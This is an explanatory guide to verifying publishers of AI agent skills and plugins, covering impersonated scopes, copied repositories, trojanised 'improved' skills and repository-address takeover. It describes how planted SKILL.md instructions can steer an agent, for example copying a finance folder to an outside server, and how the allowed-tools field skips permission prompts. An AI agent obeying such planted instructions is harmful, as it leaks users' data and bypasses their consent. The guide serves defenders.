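# Supply-chain trust for AI agent skills and plugins: publisher identity, pinned sources and content fingerprints

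## Skills, plugins and the path from author to agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other services. Skills and plugins are add-ons for agents. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads when a task calls for it. A plugin is an installable bundle that may hold several skills along with other components. Many add-ons come from strangers and run on the user's own machine, so users have to decide whom to trust and then check that the files on disk are the ones they meant to trust. In software security, this problem is called supply-chain trust.

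Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. The Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, now looks after it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have adopted the format, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a benchmark in which curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points.

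*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that on March 9, 2026, Skills.sh listed 86,800 skills, SkillsDirectory 36,109 and ClawHub 18,412. Many skills appear on more than one site. The researchers added skills they found directly on GitHub and removed duplicates, which left 238,180 distinct skills to study. The total is probably higher now, since all of these sources were growing every week.

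### What the folders contain

Take an invented example. A publisher called acme-labs offers a skill, invoice-parser, that pulls totals and due dates out of PDF invoices. (A publisher is the person or organisation that releases a skill or plugin and answers for its content.) The tools team at some company lists invoice-parser in the company's own marketplace, a catalogue of approved add-ons, and an employee in the finance department wants to install it. Because that marketplace lists plugins, acme-labs has wrapped the skill in a plugin of the same name:

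```
invoice-parser/                        the plugin
├── .claude-plugin/
│   └── plugin.json                    manifest: name, version, author
└── skills/
    └── invoice-parser/                the skill
        ├── SKILL.md                   instructions
        ├── scripts/extract.py         code
        └── references/vendors.md      further reading
```

The Agent Skills *Specification* requires only one file in a skill folder, SKILL.md. It opens with a short header, which must give a name and a description, followed by prose instructions in any form the author likes. Folders for scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates are optional. The header may also include free-form metadata, such as an author's name, but anyone who can edit the file can enter "acme-labs" as the author.

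Most skills contain no code. Holzbauer and colleagues found at least one script in 11.8% to 15.7% of skills from Skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub, and in 44.1% of those from ClawHub.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plugin can include skills, definitions of subagents (helpers to which the main agent can delegate), hooks and tool servers. Hooks are commands that run automatically at set moments, for example after every edit. Tool servers give the agent extra functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to Anthropic's documentation, an enabled plugin's hooks and servers run in every session, even if nobody uses the plugin. Someone who reads only SKILL.md may therefore miss the part of the plugin that runs most often.

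### How a client loads them, and with what permissions

A client, such as Claude Code or Codex, is the program that fetches, installs and loads a skill or plugin. Clients load skills in three stages, mainly to save room in the model's context, the text the model can take into account at one time.

1. At startup the client puts the name and description of every installed skill into the context, at a cost of roughly 100 tokens each.
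2. When a request seems to match a description, the agent loads the body of that SKILL.md. The employee asks which invoices fall due this week, the model judges that invoice-parser is relevant, and the full instructions come in.
3. The agent opens supporting files, or runs scripts, as the instructions call for them.

When the agent runs extract.py in the third stage, the script's source code never enters the context. Li and colleagues note that the model receives only the output. The model therefore can't be relied on to detect that a script does something it shouldn't, because it doesn't normally read the code.

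In Claude Code, an author can put a special marker in front of a shell command in SKILL.md, and the client runs the command and pastes in the result before the model sees the file. Anthropic documents a setting that turns this off.

Scripts and hooks run under the user's own account. Kapner (2026), in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, describes installation as giving third-party code full access to the terminal, local files and the environment variables where many developers keep passwords and access keys. Instructions can reach much the same resources through the agent. For example, a line in SKILL.md might tell the agent to copy the finance folder to an outside server "for backup". A scanner would find no script, because the agent already has a shell and a network connection and would write the command itself if it followed the instruction.

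Li and colleagues go further and argue that the framework gives an active skill the same authority as the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions to the model. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, the body of a skill instead enters the conversation as an ordinary message and stays there for the rest of the session. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that models differ in how they resolve conflicts between a skill and the user. Neither qualification changes their underlying point that nothing in the format labels a skill's text as untrusted.

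In Manual mode, Claude Code starts with read-only permissions and, according to Anthropic, asks before it edits files or runs commands that can modify the system. A skill can bypass some of these prompts. Its header may include a field called allowed-tools, and Claude Code runs the tools in that list without asking while the skill is active. Despite its name, the field doesn't restrict the skill to those tools. Isolation also differs between products. Li and colleagues observe that the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service but with full local privileges under Claude Code, where isolation from the file system and the network is optional. Unless the employee knows that isolation is on, the safe assumption is that invoice-parser can do whatever the employee can do.

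Much of this also applies to software packages from npm and PyPI, the public registries for JavaScript and Python. Strangers publish under names they choose, one install can pull in many other packages, and a bad version can follow a good one. The largest difference is that a skill's prose steers the agent, in a format with no boundary between instructions and data. Li and colleagues compare this with database queries, where programmers prevent injection attacks by sending the query and the user's values through separate channels, which a skill doesn't have. Most skills are also distributed as plain files directly from a source repository, whereas packages usually go through a build step before reaching a registry. This leaves fewer places to tamper with a skill's files, but makes it more important to protect the repository account.

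### From acme-labs to the model's context

Between the author's keyboard and the model, invoice-parser passes through six stages, and different people can alter it at each one.

| Stage | In the example | Who could change what arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | acme-labs writes the files | Its staff, or anyone who has stolen their credentials |
| Repository | acme-labs/invoice-parser on GitHub | Anyone with write access, whoever controls the account name today, and the hosting service |
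| Marketplace or registry | The company catalogue points to the repository | The catalogue's maintainers, by changing where an entry points; for a registry, its operator |
| Client | Claude Code downloads and copies the plugin | The client's maker, and the publishers of any packages the client adds |
| Installed folder | A cache folder in the employee's home directory | Any program running under the employee's account, including other skills |
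| Model context | The text the model finally reads | Whoever controls the web pages or command output that the skill brings in |

A marketplace usually stores nothing but a list. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* sets out the format, and the company's catalogue would look something like this:

```json
{
  "name": "company-tools",
  "owner": { "name": "DevTools Team" },
  "plugins": [
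    {
      "name": "invoice-parser",
      "source": { "source": "github", "repo": "acme-labs/invoice-parser" },
      "description": "Extracts totals and due dates from PDF invoices"
    }
  ]
}
```

The tools team controls the repository that holds the catalogue, and acme-labs controls the one that holds the plugin. The tools team therefore approves only the catalogue entry. The entry above doesn't specify a version, so Claude Code installs whatever is on the default branch of acme-labs's repository at the time, which may differ from what the tools team looked at. GitHub's Copilot CLI uses a similar catalogue with slightly different field names, and Microsoft's package manager for agents, APM, reads both formats.

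A registry such as ClawHub, by contrast, stores the files itself and assigns the names. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory are catalogues that refer to outside repositories, and catalogues go out of date. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 skills that marketplace indexes still listed but that were no longer in the repositories.

When the employee starts the installation, Claude Code opens a panel that describes the plugin and often lists the skills, hooks and servers it will add. For a plugin from a custom marketplace such as this company's, the panel may instead show only "Components will be discovered at installation", according to Anthropic's user instructions. Claude Code then copies the plugin into its cache and installs eligible Node.js dependencies into the same copy. The folder on disk can therefore legitimately contain files that were never in acme-labs's repository, which makes the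 two harder to compare later.

After that, the folder is as exposed as any other in the home directory. In Li and colleagues' threat model, the client reads the instructions and scripts without checking them against the version the user approved. Claude Code also watches for edits to skills in a user's personal or project skill folder and applies them in the current session. A change by another program can therefore take effect within minutes, without a restart that might alert the user.

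### Digests, commits, refs and signatures

A few tools from cryptography and version control recur whenever someone tries to secure this path.

A hash function computes a fixed-length output from a sequence of bytes of any length. With a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, changing a single byte of the input produces an unrecognisably different output, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two inputs with the same output.

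The output is the digest, which for SHA-256 is usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. If the tools team and the employee compute the same digest from their copies of a file, their copies are identical. But a skill is a folder, so to compute a digest of the whole skill (a content fingerprint), both sides have to follow the same rule for ordering and encoding the files.

A commit is a recorded state of a repository in git, the version-control system that GitHub and most other hosts use. Git identifies each commit by a hash of its content and history, typically 40 hexadecimal characters long. Altering a file results in a commit with a different hash, so a catalogue entry can fix the version by including the full hash, known as a commit pin.

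A ref is a readable name that points to a commit, such as the branch "main" or the tag "v2.0.0". People with write access to the repository can move a ref to a different commit, so "version 2.0.0 of invoice-parser" can mean one set of files on Monday and another on Friday.

A publisher uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to produce a short piece of data called a signature from a digest. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key approved that digest. They have to establish some other way whether the holder is really acme-labs.

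The difference between URL integrity and publisher identity matters throughout this subject. URL integrity is assurance that files came unaltered from a given web address, which an ordinary encrypted connection to GitHub largely provides. Publisher identity is evidence of who released the files. If acme-labs gave up its GitHub account and a stranger registered the name, the employee could download an unaltered copy from the correct address and still get the stranger's code.

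### Five questions before installing

The employee, or whoever in the company has to approve invoice-parser, needs answers to five questions. It is best to answer them in order, because carefully comparing the installed files with the reviewed ones helps little if the reviewed copy came from an impostor.

1. Who published this? The catalogue entry, the repository name and the author line all point to acme-labs, and so far none of them is proof.
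2. Which files did someone review? "We looked at invoice-parser in the spring" doesn't identify a version, and a full commit hash does.
3. Are those the files now installed? Between the review and the employee's cache folder lie a download, a copy and possibly some added packages.
4. What do the files fetch from elsewhere? If extract.py downloads a helper program each time it runs, the reviewer has never seen the helper, and its owner can replace it without touching anything in acme-labs's repository.
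5. What happens when the files change? Li and colleagues find that a user's approval attaches to the identity of the skill and not to a version of its content, so whoever modifies invoice-parser after installation inherits the trust that the employee gave to the original.

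## Finding out who published a skill

Suppose the company in the example already buys accounting software from a firm called Acme, which sends its invoices from email addresses at acme.example. The plugin comes from a GitHub account called acme-labs. Reading the plugin's files won't settle whether the account belongs to the firm. The employee needs evidence from outside the plugin that connects the account to the firm and that a stranger couldn't have set up.

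The table lists the kinds of evidence available at a first install, roughly from weakest to strongest, although the rank of a "verified" mark depends on who issued it and why.

| Evidence | Who checked what | What an impostor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Author field | Nobody checked it, though software may reject an empty field | A text editor |
| Display name on a profile | Nobody | Any account |
| Account on a code host | The host checked the login | A similar name that is still free, or the real account's credentials |
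| Registry namespace | The registry checked the right to use a prefix, if it checks at all | A plausible prefix that is still free, or a gap in the registry's rules |
| "Verified" mark | Varies with the issuer | Whatever the issuer asks for |
| Control of a domain | A host or registry looked for a record that only the domain's controller could add | A look-alike domain, or access to the real one |

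### Names that anyone can type

The author's name in SKILL.md and the author line in a plugin's manifest are both free text, and the catalogue has a similar field. Claude Code requires every marketplace file to name an owner, but according to Anthropic its validation command reads only the files inside the marketplace's own directory. The command can therefore report a missing owner, but it cannot verify that the named owner is the real one.

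Git has the same weakness. Whoever makes a commit sets its author name and email address on their own machine, and GitHub shows the profile picture of the account linked to that email address. A stranger's repository can therefore display commits that seem to come from a real Acme engineer who has never seen it.

Display names cause a similar confusion. A GitHub profile has a unique account name and a display name that other accounts can also use. Any number of people can call themselves "Acme Labs" and upload the Acme logo, so the employee should check the account name in the address bar and ignore the larger display name on the page.

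The install command can also be misleading. In Claude Code, the employee would install `invoice-parser@company-tools`. The part after the @ sign is the name of the marketplace, though it looks like a publisher, and the part before it is whatever the catalogue's maintainers called the entry. The name acme-labs doesn't appear in either part, so the employee has to open the catalogue and read the entry's source field to find the account.

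### Accounts, marks and domains

An account name is better evidence because the host enforces it. GitHub gives each name to one account at a time, and only people with write access can push files to that account's repositories. The employee can conclude that the holder of acme-labs, or someone with the holder's access, put the plugin there. The name doesn't establish who the holder is, since opening an account requires little more than a working email address. Some registries add a short wait. *AST02 — Supply Chain Compromise*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, records that publishing on ClawHub required one SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account. That wait would stop someone acting on impulse, but an attacker who plans ahead can open accounts a week early.

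A "verified" label is useful only if the buyer knows what the issuer checked. GitHub uses the word in two senses. On an organisation's profile, it means that the organisation proved control of the domain shown there. Beside a commit, it means that a cryptographic signature matched a key on somebody's account. A marketplace may also display a pass mark because a scanner found nothing wrong with the files, but that doesn't show who wrote them. If "official" or "verified" appears in a skill's description, it is the author's own claim, and agents read these descriptions when choosing between skills.

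To prove that it controls a domain, an organisation adds a code from GitHub to the domain's DNS records (the public settings that direct web traffic and mail), and GitHub checks that the code is there. Only someone who can edit the records of acme.example can pass this check. An impostor would have to break into the account where Acme manages its domain, or buy the domain if Acme let it lapse.

The impostor can exploit the same check more easily by registering acme-labs.example, passing the challenge legitimately and receiving an identical badge. The employee therefore has to compare the domain named by the badge with one from another source, such as a contract or an old invoice. The repository's own page can't be that source, because whoever controls the repository wrote it.

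A buyer can check a publisher without GitHub's badge by starting from the company website they already know and following its link to the repository. Only someone who controls Acme's website can put a link to github.com/acme-labs there, so the link is about as good evidence as the badge. A link from a GitHub profile to acme.example doesn't show that Acme owns the profile, because anyone can add one.

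### Who gets which name

Most publisher names go to whoever registers them first. These include GitHub account names and npm scopes, which are prefixes such as @acme that group packages under one owner. SafeDep's *npm Scope Squatting* notes that npm doesn't check trademarks when someone registers a scope, so the holder of @acme may be an impostor or just another business called Acme.

No central authority assigns marketplace names in Claude Code. Anthropic advises owners to choose a distinctive name because Claude Code won't let a user add two marketplaces with the same one. That rule applies only on each user's machine, so two strangers can both publish a marketplace called acme-tools, and the names conflict only if someone tries to add both.

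Anthropic's own names are an exception. If a user tries to add an outside marketplace called claude-plugins-official, Claude Code rejects it with a message that the name is reserved for official Anthropic marketplaces. The same file still passes the validation command that authors run beforehand. The reservation covers only the names on the list, so it doesn't protect other firms' names, such as Acme.

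The MCP Registry, a public index of tool servers, ties each server's name to a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher controls. The name starts with a web domain written backwards. To publish under `io.github.acme-labs/`, a person must log in to GitHub with an account that belongs to acme-labs. To publish under `example.acme/`, they put a public key in the DNS records of acme.example, or in a file at a fixed location on its website, and then prove that they hold the matching private key. If the entry points to a package on npm or PyPI, the registry also checks that the package contains the server's name. Without this check, someone could register a name under their own account or domain and attach another developer's package to it.

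An impostor can't get `example.acme/` without getting into Acme's domain or website. But the registry doesn't check whether a domain belongs to the company a reader has in mind, so an impostor can use a look-alike domain here too. The scheme also doesn't cover skills, only tool servers, so it can help with a server inside a plugin but not with the skills in the same bundle.

### The squatted scopes on ClawHub

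An organisation's scope is evidence of who published a plugin only if the registry stops other people from using it. In June 2026 researchers at Manifold Security showed that ClawHub had not always done so. ClawHub hosts add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and for other agents including Claude, and it uses npm-style scopes. Most people would assume that @openclaw belongs to the OpenClaw project and @clawhub to the registry. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports Manifold's finding that 557 of 1,508 plugins had a scope, and that 23 of those were under @openclaw or @clawhub but were owned by unrelated accounts.

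According to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*, this happened because ClawHub hadn't enforced ownership of official scopes for every package already published. VPNCentral's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools* lists seven of the plugins whose owners didn't match their scopes. For example, the account justiceessielp owned @openclaw/fiat-wallet, and bibaofeng owned two plugins under @clawhub, one for Twitter and one for arbitrage on prediction markets. A scan rated five of the seven suspicious and two clean.

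The researchers reported no outright malware among the 23 plugins, so this was more a case of borrowed authority than a proven attack. Some of the plugins did require a great deal of trust. HEAL Security mentions automatic payments, git commands run on the host machine and the export of an agent's configuration. Manifold reported the problem on June 17, and by June 19 ClawHub had unlisted all 23 and added a procedure for disputing the use of a namespace.

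A user could have caught any of them by checking which account owned the plugin instead of relying on the scope. The mismatch is obvious when an account named bibaofeng owns a plugin under the @clawhub scope. It is harder to spot when the owner has also chosen a plausible account name.

SafeDep uses "scope squatting" for a related trick in which the attacker registers an unclaimed scope that resembles the real one, based on the vendor's domain or a product name. Reserving the official scopes doesn't prevent this, because a registry can't reserve every name that a buyer might mistake for Acme's. Names without a scope can be abused in the same way. Snyk lists two malicious ClawHub skills, "clawhub" and "clawdhub1", which a user named zaycv named after the registry itself.

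### FakeGit: copied projects and copied people

The ClawHub impostors benefited from a registry's mistake, but the operators of FakeGit, a much larger campaign, needed only ordinary GitHub accounts, which they filled with imitations. *AgentBaiting* (2026), a report by the browser company Island on the AI side of the campaign, counts about 7,600 malicious repositories in all, under about 6,600 profiles. About 1,400 of the repositories were related to AI, and more than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers. The downloads led to SmartLoader, malware that installs a program for stealing passwords and active browser sessions.

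Some repositories copied an existing project. FakeGit's Mann1988/awesome-claude-skills, for example, copied ComposioHQ/awesome-claude-skills, a well-known collection with more than 67,000 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark or endorse a repository. Someone who remembered the name but not the owner could easily have landed on the copy. Comparing the full address, including the owner, with a link from a source they already trusted would have exposed it.

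Others copied a real person. The campaign's account Naveenkm007 imitated an established developer, Naveenkm07, with one extra character in the name and a closely matching profile. The attackers used it to publish an MCP server containing SmartLoader. A quick look at the owner would probably have reassured the reader, since the picture and biography looked right. Checking for a link from something the real developer controls, or comparing the account names character by character, would have exposed the imitation.

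A third kind used the name of a company's product. The repository 45d5r/databricks-mcp-server offered 263 tools for Databricks, a data-analytics platform. Someone who looked for the official server starting from Databricks's own website probably wouldn't have reached an account called 45d5r. But outsiders often write legitimate connectors for well-known products. The domain check only shows that a connector lacks the company's backing, so a buyer willing to use an unofficial one still has to find out who the outsider is.

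The 7,600 malicious repositories were spread across 6,600 profiles, an average of slightly more than one each, so a user who recognised one bad account learned almost nothing about the others. Island advises people to verify the publisher as well as the project, and not to treat a registry listing as a sign of legitimacy.

### TrojanPony: "improved" versions of popular skills

On November 26, 2026, the security firm AIR described a campaign it called TrojanPony. The attacker had copied popular skills and plugins for coding agents and published them as improved editions. The originals included ponytail, agents-council, humanizer-cli and andrej-karpathy-skills, according to iFynx's *TrojanPony* (2026). The copies first appeared between July 26 and August 1. They installed a Windows trojan but still did what the originals did, so an employee who tried one would have found that it worked.

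AIR counted 487 public repositories that still carried the malicious files on November 26, and they fall into quite different groups:

- 413 were forks of the fake skills. (A fork is a copy of a repository under another account.)
- 51 belonged to a fake PC version of the game GTA VI, one original and 50 forks by bots.
- 3 offered fraudulent AI apps.
- 20 were real repositories of a real developer, into which the attacker had pushed the files.

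Checking the account would have been enough to spot the fake skills. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) traces the first copies to an account called 0xwilliamortiz, which no longer exists. Three days after AIR's report, one of them was still on skills.sh. Zahn, in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, found it listed with an install command and passes from three security scanners. The listing's address began with 0xwilliamortiz, so anybody who knew the name of ponytail's real author could have seen that someone else had published it. Zahn advises installing skills only from the author's own repository.

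That advice works only if the reader can tell which repository came first. The repository's creation date and a link from the author's own site are more useful for this than the title, which a copy can keep. A skill named after a well-known AI researcher, such as andrej-karpathy-skills, also needn't come from him, because whoever opens a repository chooses its title, just as they choose an author field.

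The 20 hijacked repositories are a harder case. They belonged to a developer known as Akagi201 and included learning-cmake, which had 3,300 stars. According to ThreatRoundup, the attacker used a stolen access token to push the files. The account and its history were genuine, and any domain check would have given the same result as before the attack. Nothing in the table at the start of this section would have exposed these repositories, because evidence of identity is tied to an account and doesn't show who is using it.

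### Why popularity doesn't identify anyone

People who can't tell who published a skill often rely on signs that others trust it, the most familiar being stars. Five of TrojanPony's malicious repositories had 2,482 stars between them, according to the Chinese news page 凤凰网's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), and the researchers suspect that someone inflated the number. FakeGit's fake awesome-claude-skills had only 63 stars and 18 forks, which Island considers enough to look established at a glance. A reader who knew about the original, which had 67,000 stars, could have noticed the difference and become suspicious of the copy, but star counts don't identify who made either repository.

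Download counts can mislead because malicious software may be widely downloaded and because the counts can be faked. Island measured more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of FakeGit's repositories, including 149,015 from a supposed tool for parsing web pages. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a flaw in ClawHub that let anyone move a skill to first place in the rankings. According to VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts and push a malicious skill*, the researchers requested more than 20,000 downloads of their own test skill, which sent them the user name and full network name of each machine that ran it. They reported the flaw to ClawHub.

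A place in a popular collection doesn't establish who published a skill, because the person who admits it usually reviews the proposal and has no particular way to investigate the proposer. In June 2026, AIR tested this kind of review with a harmless-looking skill of its own. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the skill on GitHub to a pull request, a proposal to add files to someone else's repository. The skill passed review and reached popular marketplaces, and AIR later replaced the content behind a link in its instructions. Hoppe notes that AIR sells security products and separates what the firm reported from what he could confirm, which included the pull request and the review. In the FakeGit case, there may have been no reviewer. Island found more than 600 listings of the campaign's repositories in public registries and couldn't determine whether people had submitted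 them or the registries had indexed them automatically.

For the same reason, agreement among several sources is weaker evidence than it looks. Check Point Research's *From Stars to Upvotes* follows a campaign to spread malware that hijacks the clipboard to steal cryptocurrency. The operator promoted the software through a YouTube channel with AI-generated narrators, posts on legitimate news sites, and favourable votes and comments on VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. A careful person who checked several of these sources would have found recommendations that all came from the operator.

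Asking the agent isn't a reliable substitute either. Island's researchers asked Claude Code to find a free skill for writing cinematic prompts. In one run, it recommended a genuine repository but offered a malicious one as an alternative and included the attacker's instructions to click past Windows' security warning. In other runs, it examined the malicious repository more closely and refused to recommend it. When the researchers asked for a free Walmart connector, Gemini and ChatGPT both listed a malicious server first. The agents used the same search results and README files that a human visitor would see, some of which the attackers had written.

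### Publishers without a legal name

To keep impostors out, registries could require strong proof of identity, such as a passport or a company registration, but this could shut out many honest authors. Open-source developers have long published under pseudonyms, some out of habit and others because an employer or a government might make trouble for them. Checking documents also costs money and favours people whose documents the registry knows how to read. A legal name mostly gives people harmed by the code someone to pursue afterwards, if a court can reach that person, and doesn't make the code itself safe.

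The usual reply is that users of free software need to know that a skill comes from the same author whose earlier work they have used, and seldom need that author's legal name. A pseudonymous author can prove the connection by publishing from the same account or domain, or with the same signing key. None of the checks in the table requires government ID. The MCP Registry, for example, accepts a domain whose owner's name isn't public.

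A publisher can also build up a bad record under a pseudonym. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills* reports that the security company Acronis traced 575 malicious ClawHub skills to 13 accounts. One account, hightower6eu, had published 334 of them, and another had published 199. After finding one malicious skill from hightower6eu, a user could distrust the other 333 without knowing who ran the account.

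The reply holds only if the pseudonym has a history. FakeGit's operators used thousands of new profiles, and an honest newcomer's profile looks the same on its first day. OWASP's guide suggests checking an account's age and past activity, which is sensible but unavoidably hard on newcomers. A long record isn't conclusive either. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a compression library found on most Linux systems, for more than two years, became one of its maintainers, and in 2024 hid a backdoor in it under the same name. Needing a long record still makes an attack slower and harder, which is often enough protection for a small free skill because few attackers would spend two years on one.

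A company that needs a contract, or someone to hold liable, does need the publisher's legal name. The finance department may well need it for a tool that reads its invoices.

### Is acme-labs the Acme that the company knows?

Suppose the employee spends half an hour on the question and finds the following.

1. The manifest gives the author as "Acme". This adds nothing.
2. The catalogue entry points to acme-labs/invoice-parser. Now the employee knows which account to investigate, and can ask the tools team how they came to choose it.
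3. The account's profile has the display name "Acme Labs", the firm's logo and a link to acme.example. An impostor could have copied all of it in a few minutes.
4. The account is four years old and has eleven other repositories, two of which the company's developers have used without trouble. This is evidence of continuity, though only for the name acme-labs. A stranger with a similar name could have the same history.
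5. GitHub shows a "Verified" mark on the profile for acme.example. The employee compares the domain, letter by letter, with the one on last month's invoice, and they match.
6. The developer page on acme.example links to github.com/acme-labs.
7. The employee rings the support number in the company's contract with Acme, and a person there confirms that invoice-parser is theirs.

The fifth and sixth findings are the first to connect the account with the firm. Both depend on control of acme.example, so they count as one piece of evidence, and an intruder who had taken over the domain could have produced both. The phone call is useful because it goes through a separate channel. It would have been useless if the employee had taken the number from the repository's README.

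The employee can now record, with the date, that Acme recognises the GitHub account acme-labs and claims invoice-parser as its own. For a small tool, either the fifth or the sixth finding might have been enough on its own.

The evidence links the account to Acme, but it doesn't show that someone at Acme pushed the current files. Akagi201's repositories would have passed the same seven steps with a trojan inside. The person on the support line confirmed a product, almost certainly without a particular commit in mind.

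## Why an unchanged address does not prove an unchanged owner

The employee recorded that Acme recognised the GitHub account acme-labs on a certain date. Suppose that eight months later a colleague installs invoice-parser from the same address. The connection is encrypted, the client shows no warning and the download succeeds. The same would happen if a stranger had acquired the account in the meantime. The systems that deliver files over the web check who controls an address now but don't compare that with who controlled it at the time of the review.

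### What HTTPS and DNS prove

When a client fetches a file from acme.example, it uses DNS to find the server for that name. The server presents a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms that a particular public key belongs to acme.example. Before issuing an ordinary certificate, the authority makes the applicant show control of the domain, for example by putting a given code on the website. The client checks the certificate and sets up an encrypted connection, so nobody between the two machines can alter the file without the client detecting it.

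HTTPS gives the client URL integrity, which rules out some attacks, such as a hostile wireless network replacing the skill. It doesn't show that Acme runs the server. The certificate authority checked who controlled the domain around the time of the application, and had no reason to check for how long. If Acme forgot to renew the domain and a stranger registered it, the stranger could get a valid certificate the same day.

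DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS records, which stops outsiders from forging the records for acme.example. It doesn't protect against a change of owner, because the domain's new holder can publish genuine records.

For files on GitHub, the certificate is even less informative, because every repository on github.com shares the same one. GitHub's naming rules determine which account's files appear under github.com/acme-labs.

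### The case for treating the address as the identity

Many reviewers still approve "anything from acme.example" or "anything from github.com/acme-labs", and there is a serious argument for doing so. *Domain-Verified Skills (DVS) Protocol* (Zhou, 2026) proposes making this a standard, on the principle that "the URL is the Identity".

Identifying publishers by domain name is attractive mainly because nobody has to run a central registry. A registry costs money, has to decide who may use which name, and can get those decisions wrong, as ClawHub did with its official scopes. The web already has a working system for allocating domain names and checking who controls them, and every client can use it. Publishers also have strong reasons to look after their domains. If Acme lost acme.example, its email and website would stop working, and its staff would probably notice within hours. Customers already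 know the domain from invoices and contracts, so they don't have to learn a new kind of identifier.

Zhou's draft protocol relies on a trust root, an address prefix that the publisher declares. An agent may treat a skill as verified only if its address begins with that prefix. The skill's scripts and data files must sit under the same prefix, and the agent needs the user's explicit consent to access anything outside it. Existing skills on GitHub would work without any changes to their files. For a small publisher with a stable domain, the scheme would be easy to adopt and would prevent many careless mix-ups.

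The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one, and submission doesn't imply endorsement by the task force. Drafts are valid for at most six months, and Zhou's, dated March 2026, expired on September 3. A product that advertises "DVS verification" is therefore not following an adopted standard.

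### Testing the prefix rule

Acme could publish invoice-parser on its own website or on GitHub. Under the draft, the two cases would look like this:

```
Trust root:  https://acme.example/
Skill:       https://acme.example/.well-known/skills/invoice-parser/SKILL.md

Trust root:  https://github.com/acme-labs/
Skill:       https://github.com/acme-labs/invoice-parser/blob/main/
             skills/invoice-parser/SKILL.md
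```

Both skills pass because each address starts with its trust root. Without the final slash, the second trust root would also match an account called acme-labs-support, which anyone could register. Zhou ends every example with a slash and forbids agents from accepting plain github.com as a trust root, since that would cover every account on the site.

The rule works on Acme's own domain for as long as Acme keeps it. If a stranger acquires the domain, the stranger's skills will also pass, but a company still in business seldom loses its main domain. The risk is higher for a domain that a firm bought for a single product or one that a hobbyist pays for personally.

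The GitHub case is weaker. Suppose Acme rebrands and changes its account name from acme-labs to acme-software. A stranger then registers acme-labs, creates a repository called invoice-parser and puts a SKILL.md in the same place. The address and trust root are now identical to those above, so the stranger's skill passes, as it would under any rule based only on the text of the address.

The rule can even reject the real publisher. Until the stranger takes over the old name, GitHub forwards requests for the old address to acme-software. A client that applies the rule to the final address will refuse Acme's genuine files, because that address doesn't begin with the trust root. After the takeover, the forwarding stops and the same client accepts the stranger's files.

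Zhou acknowledges that the protocol bases trust on domain ownership and has the weaknesses of DNS and web certificates. However, GitHub owns the domain in a GitHub path, so the publisher's claim to that path depends on how GitHub reuses account names, which DNS and certificates don't control.

### How a stranger takes over a repository address

Security researchers call this kind of repository takeover "repo-jacking". In its usual form, each step is an ordinary use of GitHub's account rules, and the attacker doesn't steal a password or break into anything.

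1. Acme renames its account. The repository is now at acme-software/invoice-parser.
2. GitHub redirects the old address. GitHub (2013) introduced these redirects for git's own clone and fetch operations as well as for web pages, so clients that use the old address keep working.
3. GitHub releases the old name. According to GitHub's *Username changes*, anyone else can then claim it.
4. A stranger registers acme-labs. The redirect still works, and users of invoice-parser still get Acme's files.
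5. The stranger creates a repository called invoice-parser. GitHub removes the redirect at that moment, and the old address now leads to the stranger's files.

The company's catalogue still lists acme-labs/invoice-parser, as the tools team wrote it. After the fifth step, any client that installs the plugin from that entry gets the stranger's version, unless something other than the address specifies which files the client should accept.

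The redirect exists to prevent breakages, but GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024) points out that people are much less likely to notice that a dependency has moved if the old address keeps working. Acme could email its customers about the new name, but it has no list of the catalogues that mention the old one. If Acme had deleted the account instead of renaming it, downloads would have failed until someone re-registered the name, and the tools team might have investigated.

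A repository can also change hands with its owner's agreement. A developer who has lost interest in a skill may transfer the repository to a volunteer, and GitHub then redirects the old address to the volunteer's account. Much open-source software stays maintained this way, and most people who take over such projects are honest. But a company that approved the skill because it trusted the first developer will now receive updates from someone it has never vetted.

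### GitHub's protection for popular repositories

GitHub doesn't let every old address go. When someone renames an account, it permanently retires the combination of owner name and repository name for certain public repositories, so that nobody can create a repository at that address again. GitHub's *Username reference* lists three conditions, any one of which is enough:

- more than 100 clones (full copies made with git) in the week before the rename
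- more than 100 uses by GitHub Actions, its automation service, in the same week
- an action in the repository that GitHub lists on its own Marketplace

For a skill, usually only the first condition is relevant. It measures use in a single week, so a skill that gained thousands of users over a year can still fail the condition if it was little used in the last week. A specialised tool such as invoice-parser, with perhaps forty corporate customers who each install it once, might never come close to meeting it.

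Retirement also applies only to individual repositories, not to the account name. Even if GitHub retired acme-labs/invoice-parser, a stranger could register acme-labs and publish acme-labs/receipt-parser. Under Zhou's rule, that new skill would pass the check against the trust root for acme-labs. A company that had approved the whole account instead of one repository would also accept it.

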